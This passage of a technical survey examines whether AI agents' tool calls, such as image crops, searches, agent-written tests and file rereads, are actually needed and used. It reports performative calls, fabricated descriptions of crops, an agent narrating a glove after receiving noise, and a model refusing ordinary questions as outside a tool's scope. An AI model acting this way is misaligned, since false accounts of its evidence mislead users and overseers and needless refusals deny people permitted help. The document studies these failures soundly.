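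Measuring probabilities helps, but it can miss the value of checks when the agent is already confident. In the nine confirming runs, the correct answer's score rises from 0.90 to 1.00, which passes Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.05. If the agent had been 97% sure, the rise would be only 0.03. Then 97 of every 100 checks would count as not needed, although the 100 checks together would correct three answers.

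An audit of how an agent uses its calls should report each call's expected value before its result was known. Auditors can estimate this by averaging the effect over many calls made in similar situations, as long as they define those situations without looking at the results. An audit of one particular answer should instead report the call's effect in that run, because the purpose is to find out what that answer depended on.

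Neither figure separates a real check from a performative one when the crop matches the agent's answer. In both cases the agent answers 8 before and after seeing the crop, and it may still answer 8 after a random crop. The difference appears only when the crop contradicts the answer. A researcher could test this by editing the returned image so that the last character reads B. An agent that really checks should change its answer or at least notice the conflict, while a performative one will still answer 8. The ToolGate experiment with false detector reports was a test of this kind, and the model did follow the reports. The original photograph has to be unclear enough to allow either reading, or a sensible agent may reject the edited crop.

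### One rerun proves little

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ even if nobody intervenes. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 70% of the time, with or without a certain call. If we compare one run with the call to one without it, exactly one will be correct 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The call will look helpful in half of those pairs and harmful in the other half.

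A single pair of runs can hide a real effect in the same way. If the call raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, there is still a 50% chance that the runs with and without it are both right or both wrong, and a 10% chance that only the run without it is right.

The remedy is to repeat both versions many times. With 50 runs of each, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points takes about 400 runs of each.

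Du and colleagues faced this problem in mathematical reasoning. They collected 1,800 solutions to 180 problems from each of three small models. At every step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They measured a step's effect as the change in that rate from just before the step to just after it. One self-check made no difference, while a similar-looking one later in the same solution raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

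Fifty runs are too few to measure a 10-point effect at a single step. Testing each step separately at the usual 5% significance level would also produce false alarms, about 15 in a solution with 300 useless steps. Du and colleagues instead looked for places where the rate shifted and stayed at its new level, which pools the runs from neighbouring steps. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had shifted the rate by more than 10 points. For the smallest model, with extended thinking turned off, only 1.8% of steps met this standard.

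Testing an agent on the same questions with and without a tool makes better use of a given number of runs, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Only the questions whose result changed carry information, though, so there have to be enough of them. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, gave two software agents 25 debugging tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 9 with access to error logs and 6 without any of the optional tools. Even if all the changes were in the same direction, a difference of three tasks would have a p-value of 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 with the logs and 5 without any optional tools, which makes a real benefit more likely, but the two results aren't independent because both agents worked on the same 25 tasks.

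To test a single call, the original and edited versions should start from the same saved point, and some reruns should make no edits, to show how much the results vary by themselves. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, which pairs each altered action with a replay of the original as a placebo.

A saved state can also be less complete than it looks. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of the language model. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. They differed because the software had not saved its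 position in the random number sequence. Once it did, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault.

A crop tool has no such randomness, but the model does. Shah notes that commercial services can give varying outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how many requests the service processes together. Peng and colleagues read the answer's probabilities, which avoids the noise from drawing a single answer but doesn't capture variation in what the agent would have written next.

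### Effects that the test creates

A test can also make a useless call look valuable. This probably happened when DeepEyes had to answer just after writing that it would zoom in. Suppose this interruption lowers the probability the model gives to a plate number it can already read to 0.40, and any returned image, even a random patch, brings it back to 0.85. The call seems to add 0.45, but only because the interruption lowered the probability first. This call would count as needed but not used, so calls in that group are weak evidence that the act of calling helps a model.

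Random patches can cause the opposite distortion. Peng and colleagues stopped runs on V* at the first call, using a model they had trained to rely on its crops. Accuracy with the real crop was 6.8 points higher than when the model answered at once, but 11.0 points higher than with a random patch. The random patches must therefore have lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which the larger figure includes. To guard against both distortions, Peng and colleagues credit a call with the smaller of the two gains. In the example of the interrupted model, the gain is 0.45 over answering at once and zero over random patches, so the credit is zero. The safeguard fails only if both comparisons are distorted.

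Artificial changes can also hide an effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. About a quarter of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of sentences the model had generated at that point. The handwritten ones also changed the final decision much less. A noise image is at least as foreign to an agent as a handwritten sentence, so an agent that ignores noise may still use its real crops.

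Redrawing a step can make it seem to matter when it doesn't, because every later step changes too. Suppose an agent opens with a remark about the weather and then picks the right van 60% of the time. In the run under study, it picked the right one. Redrawing from the remark onward lowers the success rate from 100% to 60%, so the remark seems to matter. Shah attributes the outcome to the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, here the choice of van. Du and colleagues compare the success rate before and after each step. The remark leaves it at 60%, and the choice of van raises it to 100%.

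For a zoom, forcing an answer can overstate the effect of the call, and letting the agent continue freely can understate it, because the agent may zoom again. A compromise is to let the agent continue freely and keep only the runs in which it chose not to zoom. This avoids interrupting the model or showing it a strange image. But if the agent skips the zoom only 5% of the time, getting 50 usable runs takes about 1,000 attempts. In those runs, the model may also have happened to write something that settled the question, in which case their success rate would make the zoom look less necessary than it was.

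## Can a performative call be recognised without an experiment?

All the experiments so far require someone to rerun the agent or stop it partway, and most people who read a trace can't do either. They can look for signs in the text and the returned images, or ask another model to judge the crops. If the agent's weights are public, they can also examine its internal activity. None of these methods shows what the agent would have done without the call, but they may help readers estimate how likely it is that the call was performative.

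### Signs in the trace

The agent's account of what it saw is a poor guide to whether a call was performative. In two of the examples that Peng and colleagues print in full, the model zoomed in to answer the questions about the shopping cart and the shovel. Both times it then wrote "I can clearly see" and named the right answer, but only the shopping cart zoom had changed its answer.

The agent's written reasoning before the call is more informative. Wang and colleagues searched this reasoning for the first explicit answer, such as "I think it's rubber", in runs by DeepEyes, Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 on V*, and compared it with the final answer. The agent had already stated its final answer before the call in about 58% of runs in the group they label "calling without looking", compared with about 28% in the calibrated group.

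Suppose those rates hold for Mini-o3 by itself. If a run belongs to one of these two groups, there is a 43% chance that it is a case of calling without looking. Finding an early answer that matches the final one raises the chance to 61%, and finding none lowers it to 31%. This check is useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but it is far from enough to classify any single run.

An honest check can also begin with an early answer. Someone who thinks a character is an 8 and zooms in to make sure has already committed to an answer. Such checks may explain many of the 28%. The comparison is less independent than it looks, because Wang and colleagues measured the model's confidence immediately after the reasoning they searched. A model that has just written the right answer will usually score high at that point, and a high score before the first call is enough to put a run in the "calling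 without looking" group.

The most reliable sign is that no tool ran at all. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, found that fewer than 10% of Thyme's runs called a visual tool, although its text often referred to a cropped image that didn't exist. Other signs need more care:

| Sign | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| The code only reloads the original image | Strong evidence that the return added no new detail |
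| The crop doesn't contain the target | Strong evidence that the crop didn't reveal the answer, though it may have ruled out a place or misled the agent |
| The text describes something that the crop doesn't show | Strong evidence that the description came from elsewhere |
| The agent requests almost the same rectangle again | Fair evidence against the later call, none against the first |
| The crop is very small | Almost none |
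| The agent abandons a crop for an unrelated area | Weak, because this is a sensible response to a miss |
| The agent uses up its calls | Strong evidence that the run failed, weak evidence that it ignored its crops |
| The final answer is correct | Almost none |

Several of these come from an audit of 1,528 Mini-o3 runs on V*, in which Wang and colleagues looked for signs of poor planning. They list small crops as a problem because 38% of the crops covered less than 4% of the photograph, but a crop that small may be what the agent needs. Peng and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the targets on V* cover less than 0.11% of the photograph, so a crop covering 4% is at least 36 times as large as these targets. Repeatedly shifting the crop by about 3% within the same area, as the failed runs did, is a better sign of poor planning.

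In the same audit, all 20 runs that reached the limit of 12 calls ended without a correct answer. Jumps to an unrelated area made up 56.4% of moves in those runs, compared with 27.6% in the others. This is poor searching, but the agent may still have been using the results of its calls. Mini-o3 behaved in much the same way when researchers gave it random crops, because it had detected that the glove was missing.

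Strange reasoning can also mislead a reader about whether a tool call affected the answer. In the example of the man in green shorts, the crop changed the agent's answer from correct to wrong. A reader might still conclude that the agent had ignored the crop, because it wrote that it couldn't see any such man on the boat and then guessed where he would have been "if he existed".

### Asking a judge about the crop

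Checking every returned image by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another model do it. The simplest check is whether the crop shows what the question is about. Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, without the agent's reasoning. A run passed if GPT-4o found any relevant object clearly visible in at least one crop. Among runs with correct answers on V*, 57% passed for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. About 80% passed for CodeV, which Hou and colleagues trained with rewards from a similar judge.

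This test is lenient. For the question about the cart and the dog, a crop that shows only the dog would pass, although it can't show which side the cart is on. An agent that makes more calls also has more chances to pass.

Liu and colleagues, who replaced crops in finished traces, ask two stricter questions. *Relevance* is whether the crops support everything in the agent's answer. *Sufficiency* is whether GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops and their coordinates alone. They had GPT-4o make each judgement five times and took the majority result. The table shows the results on V*.

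| | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 50.0% | 26.2% |
| Sufficiency | 59.4% | 41.0% |
| Sufficiency, questions about one object | 85.4% | 45.0% |
| Sufficiency, questions about relative position | 19.4% | 34.7% |

Most of DeepEyes's low-scoring crops were for questions about the relative position of two objects. A crop showing only one of them isn't sufficient to answer the question, but it may still be useful. For example, an agent asked whether a dog is left of a cart may already see the cart in the full photograph and need the crop only to find the dog. Scoring crops by sufficiency therefore underrates those that supply one missing piece of information.

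GPT-4o's verdicts on both relevance and sufficiency matched those of human annotators in about 90% of cases on V* and between 86% and 88% on HR-Bench. But when Liu and colleagues slightly increased the randomness of GPT-4o's output, Pixel Reasoner's relevance score rose from 26% to 36%, close to the 37% that human annotators gave it. DeepEyes still scored higher than Pixel Reasoner in every version of the test on V*, so these judges are better at ranking agents than at estimating how often an agent's crops are relevant.

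### A good crop can go unused

Human agreement shows that the judge assesses the picture correctly, but not that the agent used it. Liu and colleagues make this distinction too. Their relevance score concerns the agent's stated reasoning, and they rely on replacing the crops to learn about the underlying process.

In the number plate example, a judge would approve a sharp crop of the plate whether the agent needed it, had already read the number in the full photograph, or ignored the crop. The judge can detect only the crop that shows the shop window instead of the plate. Telling the other cases apart would require knowing what the agent could read in the full photograph and what it would have answered if the tool had returned a different crop.

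DeepEyes is a clear example of the gap. More than half of its crops on V* were sufficient to answer the question, yet its accuracy stayed the same when it received random crops. Hou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three agents and counted how often something changed after a random crop took the place of the real one:

| Share of questions with a change | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner | CodeV |
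|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 5.2% | 28.3% | 82.7% |
| In later tool calls | 0.5% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| In the final answer | 5.2% | 1.0% | 8.9% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. Its reasoning and next moves do depend on them, but when the crop was wrong, its answer changed on only about one question in eleven. CodeV often went back to reasoning in text or simply answered. So a crop that contains the target and visibly shapes the reasoning can still make no difference to the answer.

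### How judges compare with the causal tests

Peng and colleagues measured how well a judge's approval of a crop predicts that the call was both needed and used. They had two judges assess crops from calls they had already tested for need and use. The first was GPT-4o with the prompt from CodeV's training, and only its top score counted as approval. The second was the agent itself, with a prompt from a training method called FaithEyes. It saw only the question and the crop and had to say whether the crop was helpful. The table shows what share of each set of calls was both needed and used.

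| | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 11.8% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| Calls in runs with a correct answer | 12.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Calls that GPT-4o approved | 21.0% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Calls that the agent approved | 14.7% | 20.9% | 22.6% |

Approval roughly doubles the chance that a call was useful, except when the agent judged its own crops on V*, where approval adds only 3 percentage points. About four in five approved calls still fail at least one test. The second row shows why a correct final answer is a weak sign that a call was useful.

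A rejection doesn't prove that a call was performative either. On V*, GPT-4o approved 23.4 of every 100 calls. About 5 of these were useful, meaning both needed and used, but so were almost 7 of the 76.6 it rejected. It therefore approved 42% of the useful calls and 21% of the others.

These judges can't be expected to detect need, since they don't know what the agent could already see, but they did little better on use alone. Of the calls that GPT-4o approved on V*, 26.9% passed the test for use, compared with 15.1% of all calls. The standard is imperfect, because a call that helps by less than 0.05 fails and a few useless calls pass by luck, but these faults are too small to explain why most approved calls failed.

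The human check by Ma and colleagues seems to contradict this result, since it confirmed 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's rescues and 93% of Qwen3-VL's.

Much of the difference comes from which calls each study examined. Peng and colleagues included every call by a model that rarely made useful ones. Ma and colleagues started with answers that had improved when the tool was available, so many of the calls they examined were probably useful. On V*, GPT-4o approved 42% of the useful calls and 21% of the rest, and 21% of the calls it approved were useful. If 60% of the calls had been useful, the same approval rates would have made 75% of its approved calls useful.

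Ma and colleagues' check is good evidence that most of the rescuing crops showed the right thing, but finding out how many of those rescues depended on the crop would require replacing it. The reviewers saw the agent's reasoning as well as its crops, and a fluent explanation can make a crop seem more important than it was. DeepEyes's confident description of the glove, written after it had received noise, would sound sensible next to a real crop of a glove. Agreement between a person and a model makes a careless verdict less likely, but the same explanation could persuade both of them.

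### Looking inside the model

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. To build a probe that predicts whether a tool is needed, researchers record the hidden state just before the model decides whether to make a call, label whether each case needs the tool, and test the probe on questions it wasn't trained on. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a probe of this kind.

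If such a probe is accurate, the hidden state must contain information about whether the tool is needed. This does not establish that the model "knows" whether it needs the tool, because it may not use that information when deciding whether to make the call. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B made most of its calls on V* when it was already confident of the correct answer.

The experiment with rows of small shapes showed the same gap between what a classifier can read and what the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's hidden states and measured how much its predictions changed. How easily a classifier could detect a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

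A probe could still help find performative calls. Researchers could train it to predict the agent's final answer from the hidden state before the call, much as Boppana and colleagues did for written reasoning. It would also reveal early commitments that the agent never writes down. But it would have the same weakness as the written sign, because a model that leans towards an 8 before the call may still change its answer if the crop shows a B.

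A probe for tool need does not eliminate experiments either. It needs labels, and the most direct way to get them is to run the model with and without the tool. Once trained, the probe can assess a new call without another run, but only new comparisons can show whether it remains accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Attention seems to offer a more direct view. In each layer, a language model has several attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token j a weight a_j, with all the weights adding up to 1, and outputs

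Σ_j a_j · v_j

where v_j is the information that token j offers. Adding up the weights on the crop's tokens gives the share of attention that went to the crop.

That share is hard to interpret. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its v_j is close to zero. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language models consistently give large weights to certain image tokens that are irrelevant to the text, and that removing these tokens doesn't hurt performance. A low share at the moment of answering can also mislead, because if the agent copied the plate number from the crop into its reasoning, the answer can draw on that text with little attention to the crop. The crop's pixels couldn't have affected the answer if every later token gave the crop zero weight, but standard attention never assigns a weight of exactly zero.

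Attribution methods measure how strongly the answer's score responds to each part of the input. One of the best known, *integrated gradients*, gradually changes a baseline input into the real one and adds up the effect of each pixel along the way. If only the crop changes, starting from a black image, the pixel values A_i satisfy

Σ_i A_i = U(real crop) − U(black image)

where U is the score of the correct answer. The right-hand side is the evidence value with a black image as the substitute. If the real crop of the plate gives a score of 0.85 and a black one gives 0.42, the pixel values must add up to 0.43. Attribution can add a map of which parts of the crop produced the gain, such as the plate or the bumper beneath it. The total, however, comes from the same comparison as a swap experiment and depends just as much on the choice of substitute.

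## Do the same tests work for repeated searches and other tools?

For any tool that only reads information, you can test whether a call was needed in the same way as for a crop. Testing whether the agent used the results is harder, because you have to replace them with something uninformative. You can replace a crop with another part of the same photograph, but there is no equivalent substitute for a page of search results.

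Suppose the user asks when the company named on the side of the white van was founded, and the agent searches the web. A researcher could replace the results in several ways:

| Substitute | What it keeps fixed | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Results of an unrelated query | Text of the call, format, rough length | The topic, so the agent can easily see that something went wrong |
| Pages on the same topic without the answer | The topic as well | The other facts on offer, some of which may mislead |
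| The real pages without the supporting sentences | Almost everything except the evidence | Little, though other sentences may still hint at the answer |
| The earlier results again | Everything the agent had already read | Little, though the agent may notice the repetition |
| An empty result or a placeholder | Text of the call | Length and format, and "nothing found" is itself evidence |
| The real pages with the answer altered | Everything except one fact | The agent now has false evidence |

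For a file, the nearest equivalent of a random crop is another passage from the same file. It keeps the programming language, style and length, but may contain code that the agent can use. Test reports are harder to replace. Some testing programs print little or nothing when every test passes, so an agent may read an empty report as a pass. A report from a different test keeps the format but may point to a real fault elsewhere.

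Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tried three of these substitutes on questions that each came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the supporting facts. Models called unrelated paragraphs useless 97% to 100% of the time, paragraphs on the same topic 84% to 97%, and the question's own pages without the supporting facts 76% to 97%. An unrelated paragraph is therefore like a black image, which an agent can recognise as a fault, while a page without its key sentences is closer to a crop with the target masked.

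*Search-G1* (2026) alters the fact that contains the answer. If the agent's answer stays the same, it probably depended little on that fact. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the agent may have weighed the evidence, copied whatever the page said, or become confused.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) improves the agent's search results instead of degrading them. One condition put the correct page at the top of the agent's first results but let the agent decide whether to open it. If the agent still fails, the cause isn't a missing search result, so this design helps separate failing to find evidence from failing to read or use it.

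### What a second search can add

Unlike a repeated crop, a repeated web search may return new results because the index has changed or the agent has reworded its query. It may also return the same pages in a different order.

Write Y for the answer, H for everything in the model's input before the first search, and O₁ and O₂ for the two sets of results. The information they provide together splits into two parts:

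I(Y; O₁, O₂ | H) = I(Y; O₁ | H) + I(Y; O₂ | H, O₁)

The last term measures what the second search adds. It is zero if O₂ only repeats O₁, however informative those pages are. A new page that agrees with an old one can still add information. Suppose two founding years are equally likely and each page is right 80% of the time. One page raises the probability of its year to 80%. A second, independent page with the same year raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%, but a page that copied the first would leave it at 80%.

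The natural substitute for the second search's results is therefore the first search's results. Suppose the correct year scores 0.50 after the first search and 0.80 after the second. If the score is 0.55 when the second call returns the old pages, the new material contributed 0.25. Unrelated pages might confuse the agent and lower the score to 0.40, so the new material would seem to have contributed 0.40.

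### Scoring each search by information gain

In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) score every search turn during training using the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, as Peng and colleagues do for free-form answers. If ℓ_t is this value after turn t, the gain of the turn is ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}. For example, if the average probability per token goes from 0.10 to 0.50 after one search and stays at 0.50 after the next, the first search has a gain of log(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 and the second has a gain of 0.

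This is close to the decision value, since it compares the model before and after a turn without using a substitute. A turn includes the agent's reasoning, the text of its query and the results, so any of them could have produced the gain. The gains add up to the total change over the run, so the first of two equally good searches gets all the credit. *InfoPO* (2026) instead measures how the agent's next action changes when the real feedback is masked. That is closer to a test of use and resembles Visual Feedback Dependency.

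A search can also help indirectly. It might reveal only the van company's former name, which the agent then searches for. IGPO accounts for this by putting the gains from different turns on a common scale, then adding the gains of all later turns to a turn's credit. However, this also gives credit to a useless search that comes before a good one.

Training on both these scores and the final result, rather than the final result alone, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question sets from 51.9 to 60.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 32.3 to 48.9. The scores are evidently informative on average, but individual scores can be wrong.

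One training question asked for the author of *Childhood*, and the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy. The agent searched and settled on Nathalie Sarraute, who also wrote a book with that title. The turn scored −0.81, meaning that the average probability per token of "Leo Tolstoy" fell to about 44% of its earlier value. The search had returned relevant evidence, but the question had several correct answers and the score was based on only one. The method also can't score a search when nobody knows the answer. But it doesn't depend on the type of output a tool returns, so it could suit agents that can both search text and crop images, the setting of *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026).

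### Searching on after useless results

An agent may judge its results correctly and still not act on that judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues made a search tool fail in controlled ways and asked agents, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

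The original prompt didn't include the limit on actions or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the models may have had no reason to stop searching. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore told the models about both. The three smallest models then mostly answered on the last permitted action. When the limit doubled from eight to sixteen actions, they answered on the sixteenth instead and did no better.

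To separate stopping on evidence from stopping by the clock, the researchers compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer now | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer now | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should have a positive Δ. On their own, all four open models had a negative Δ, between −0.11 and −0.02. The researchers then added a rule that, after five useless results in a row, the software would accept only a final answer. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without the rule, but it still used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

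These searches fall between the earlier categories. The agents clearly read the results, because they described them accurately. But they usually searched again regardless of what they had read, and the forced answers suggest that many of those searches weren't needed.

### Retrieved evidence, used and unused

Search results matter a great deal on questions that a model can't answer from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved the key evidence and others had not. Agents with the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for agents without it. Comparing agents on the same questions removes differences in difficulty, but the agents that found the evidence may also have been better at using it. Where agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made 14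 fewer searches on average, so a long series of searches is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that four agents used the answer-supporting evidence they retrieved only 25% to 32% of the time, counting evidence as used if it appears in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true, because an agent that retrieves the same fact four times needs to use it only once, and the count depends on what the agent writes down. The agents also based most of their queries on their own guesses rather than on earlier results, so they were often looking for support for an answer they already had in mind.

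A page can contribute to the answer without containing it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested the documents a search agent had read and found that a document's usefulness on its own didn't predict its causal effect in a search with several steps. For example, a page about the van company's founder might not give the founding year but could supply the name for the next query.

Removing old results from a run is an easy way to test whether an agent still depends on them. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the results of the five most recent turns and replaced older ones with a placeholder, leaving the calls and the reasoning in place. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 11.7 percentage points to a loss of 4.8, depending on the model, search engine and test. Models that struggled to find the evidence in long inputs gained the most,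 while the strongest models gained little or lost accuracy.

Old results can matter even when removing them leaves the score unchanged. On one test, GPT-OSS-120B scored 79.4% with old results and 79.5% without them, but it made about 69 more calls per question when they were removed. The agents could reopen earlier pages, and their notes could still contain what they had read, which is the same leak that affects swapped crops. For coding agents, *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports that masking old results cut costs by 10% to 56% in four set-ups, while the relative change in the share of tasks solved ranged from −12% to +9%.

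### Need, utility and mere availability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, score each question without a tool and with a compulsory call. They define the tool's utility as

Δ(x) = score with the call − score without it

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the utility has the same kind of ceiling as the expected benefit of a look. By their definition, a question needs the tool if the model does badly without it, even if the tool doesn't help. Their "utility" is therefore closer than their "need" to what we earlier called "needed".

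In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 500 entities from real chat logs. A web search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that it hadn't done well from memory, but worsened 32% of the 150 that it had. Using a calculator can also lower accuracy. When Llama 3.2 3B could decide for itself when to use a calculator on a set of arithmetic problems, it called it 97% of the time and scored 2%. It scored 14% when the researchers limited it to calls on 20% of the problems.

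The framework also compares each model with an ideal policy that calls a tool only when the call turns out to help. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search, and 0.94 under the ideal policy. Part of the ideal policy's advantage may be luck, because it uses the better of two runs once both results are known. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without a tool, picking the better run would score 75%, and a useless tool would seem able to add 25 points. Wu, Lee and colleagues also found that need is easier to predict than utility from a model's hidden states.

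Iskandar and Gamez define the marginal tool utility of a single call as the probability that the agent solves the task given everything up to and including the call, minus the probability given everything before it. They had GPT-5.4 read the trace and judge only whether each call's utility was positive, although they could have estimated the utility with repeated runs. A tool's score is its number of positive calls minus its number of other calls. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the error logs scored +25, a team chat −35 and an issue tracker −30.

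Such a total can mislead, because calls with no effect don't cancel calls that helped. The judge marked 23 issue-tracker calls as useful and 53 as not, but the 23 still helped. Removing the chat and the tracker raised the share of useful calls from 40% to 67%. The share for error-log calls barely changed, from 66% to 67%, so the improvement came almost entirely from dropping the other two tools. The agent solved 8 of 25 tasks before the change and 9 after. That is reasonable evidence that it could do without those tools, but it doesn't validate the judge's verdict on any one call.

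A tool can also change an answer when the agent never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*When Tools Get in the Way*, 2026) wrote 500 easy questions and paired each with a related but useless tool. For instance, they asked for the capital of Australia and offered a tool that looks up data about places. Six models, none newer than 2025, answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it available.

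| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool available | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Flash-Lite lost 380 correct answers but called the tool on only 39 questions, so at least 341 of the losses happened without a call. It had previously identified an anemometer correctly, but now replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Adding one sentence to its instructions to clarify the tool's scope raised its score from 23.4% to 64.4%.

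Testing single calls would miss this effect, since there is usually no call to test. In a comparison of whole runs, the effect can hide a real gain from the tool, just as a crop tool's description can.

### Checks before acting

Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, studied a check designed to add no information. An agent had to open a door in a simulation. An up-to-date register listed which key worked, and the instructions stated that an optional inspection would only repeat the register. The agent inspected a key before opening the door in 14 of 48 sessions. In three of those 14, it had already named the right key before the inspection.

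Yin then ran the same 48 layouts with a short exchange before the task, in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood." The agent made no inspections. It opened every door in both conditions and used the same key in each matched pair, so measuring success alone would have missed all 14 changes.

In this design, the researcher changes something irrelevant that affects whether the agent makes the call, then checks whether the outcome changes too, so no call has to be deleted from the trace. This works only if the change has no other effect on the outcome, which is plausible for a remark about penguins. In another experiment, the order of the tools also affected whether the agent checked first. It did so in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top of the list and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was there.

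A third experiment shows why it matters to count proposed calls, completed calls and outcomes separately. In 12 of 48 sessions, the agent asked for two inspections at once. The software allowed one call at a time, so it rejected both and ended the session. For those sessions, a log of completed calls would show no inspections and 12 unexplained failures. All these results come from one model, DeepSeek's Flash, with Chinese prompts. They also don't cover checks that could reveal something, which can be worth making even when they usually confirm the answer.

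### Tests and rereads by coding agents

Coding agents often write their own tests before submitting a change. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on a set of 500 real software problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Models differ in too many ways for that comparison to reveal much, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models:

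| Model | New instruction | Solved, before → after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | 27 | 27 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | 17 | 22 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | 43 | 56 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | 48 | 57 | −33% |

None of the differences in the totals is statistically significant, but Kimi's is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may still have helped. The many changes on individual problems are weak evidence that tests mattered, because each model attempted each problem only once per instruction. Kimi's outcome changed on 21% of the problems where it stopped writing tests and on 16% of those where it wrote them both times, so most of the changes look like ordinary variation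 between runs.

The agents' test files also contained more print statements than assertions. Much of this "testing" showed the agents what the program did, which they could still see by running existing tests or one-off commands. *REAgent* (2026) gives tests a larger role in its procedure and reports that they can substantially improve results even when many are faulty. On average, only 23% to 46% of the tests it generated were correct.

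The evidence on rereading files is less direct. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same tasks in cleaner and messier versions of the same code. On the cleaner version, agents returned 34% less often to files they had already edited, and they completed almost the same share of tasks (91.3%, compared with 92.1% on the messier version). The extra rereads could have been useless, or they could equally have been necessary in the messy code and prevented failures.

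Removing a reading tool altogether has a large effect, but partly because the agent then searches at length for another way to read the code, much like the retry loops with random crops. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), removing a code-reading tool made Qwen3-32B fail 60 of 500 tasks that it had solved before. On those tasks, its average number of steps rose from 29 to 74, and three-quarters of the runs reached the model's input limit.

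Whether a call made a difference also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks in the same codebase. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code in the first turn but only 35.4% in the fifth. They kept passing the tests while writing new versions of functions that already existed. The missing reads made no difference to the pass rate, but the duplicate functions matter to anyone who has to maintain the code.

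### Calls that change the world

Every test so far assumes that a call only brings back information. An agent that edits a file, sends an email or buys a ticket also changes the world, and later calls return what they do because of that change. Write W for the state of the world and T for a call. Then

- Wₜ₊₁ = s(Wₜ, Tₜ): the call changes the world.
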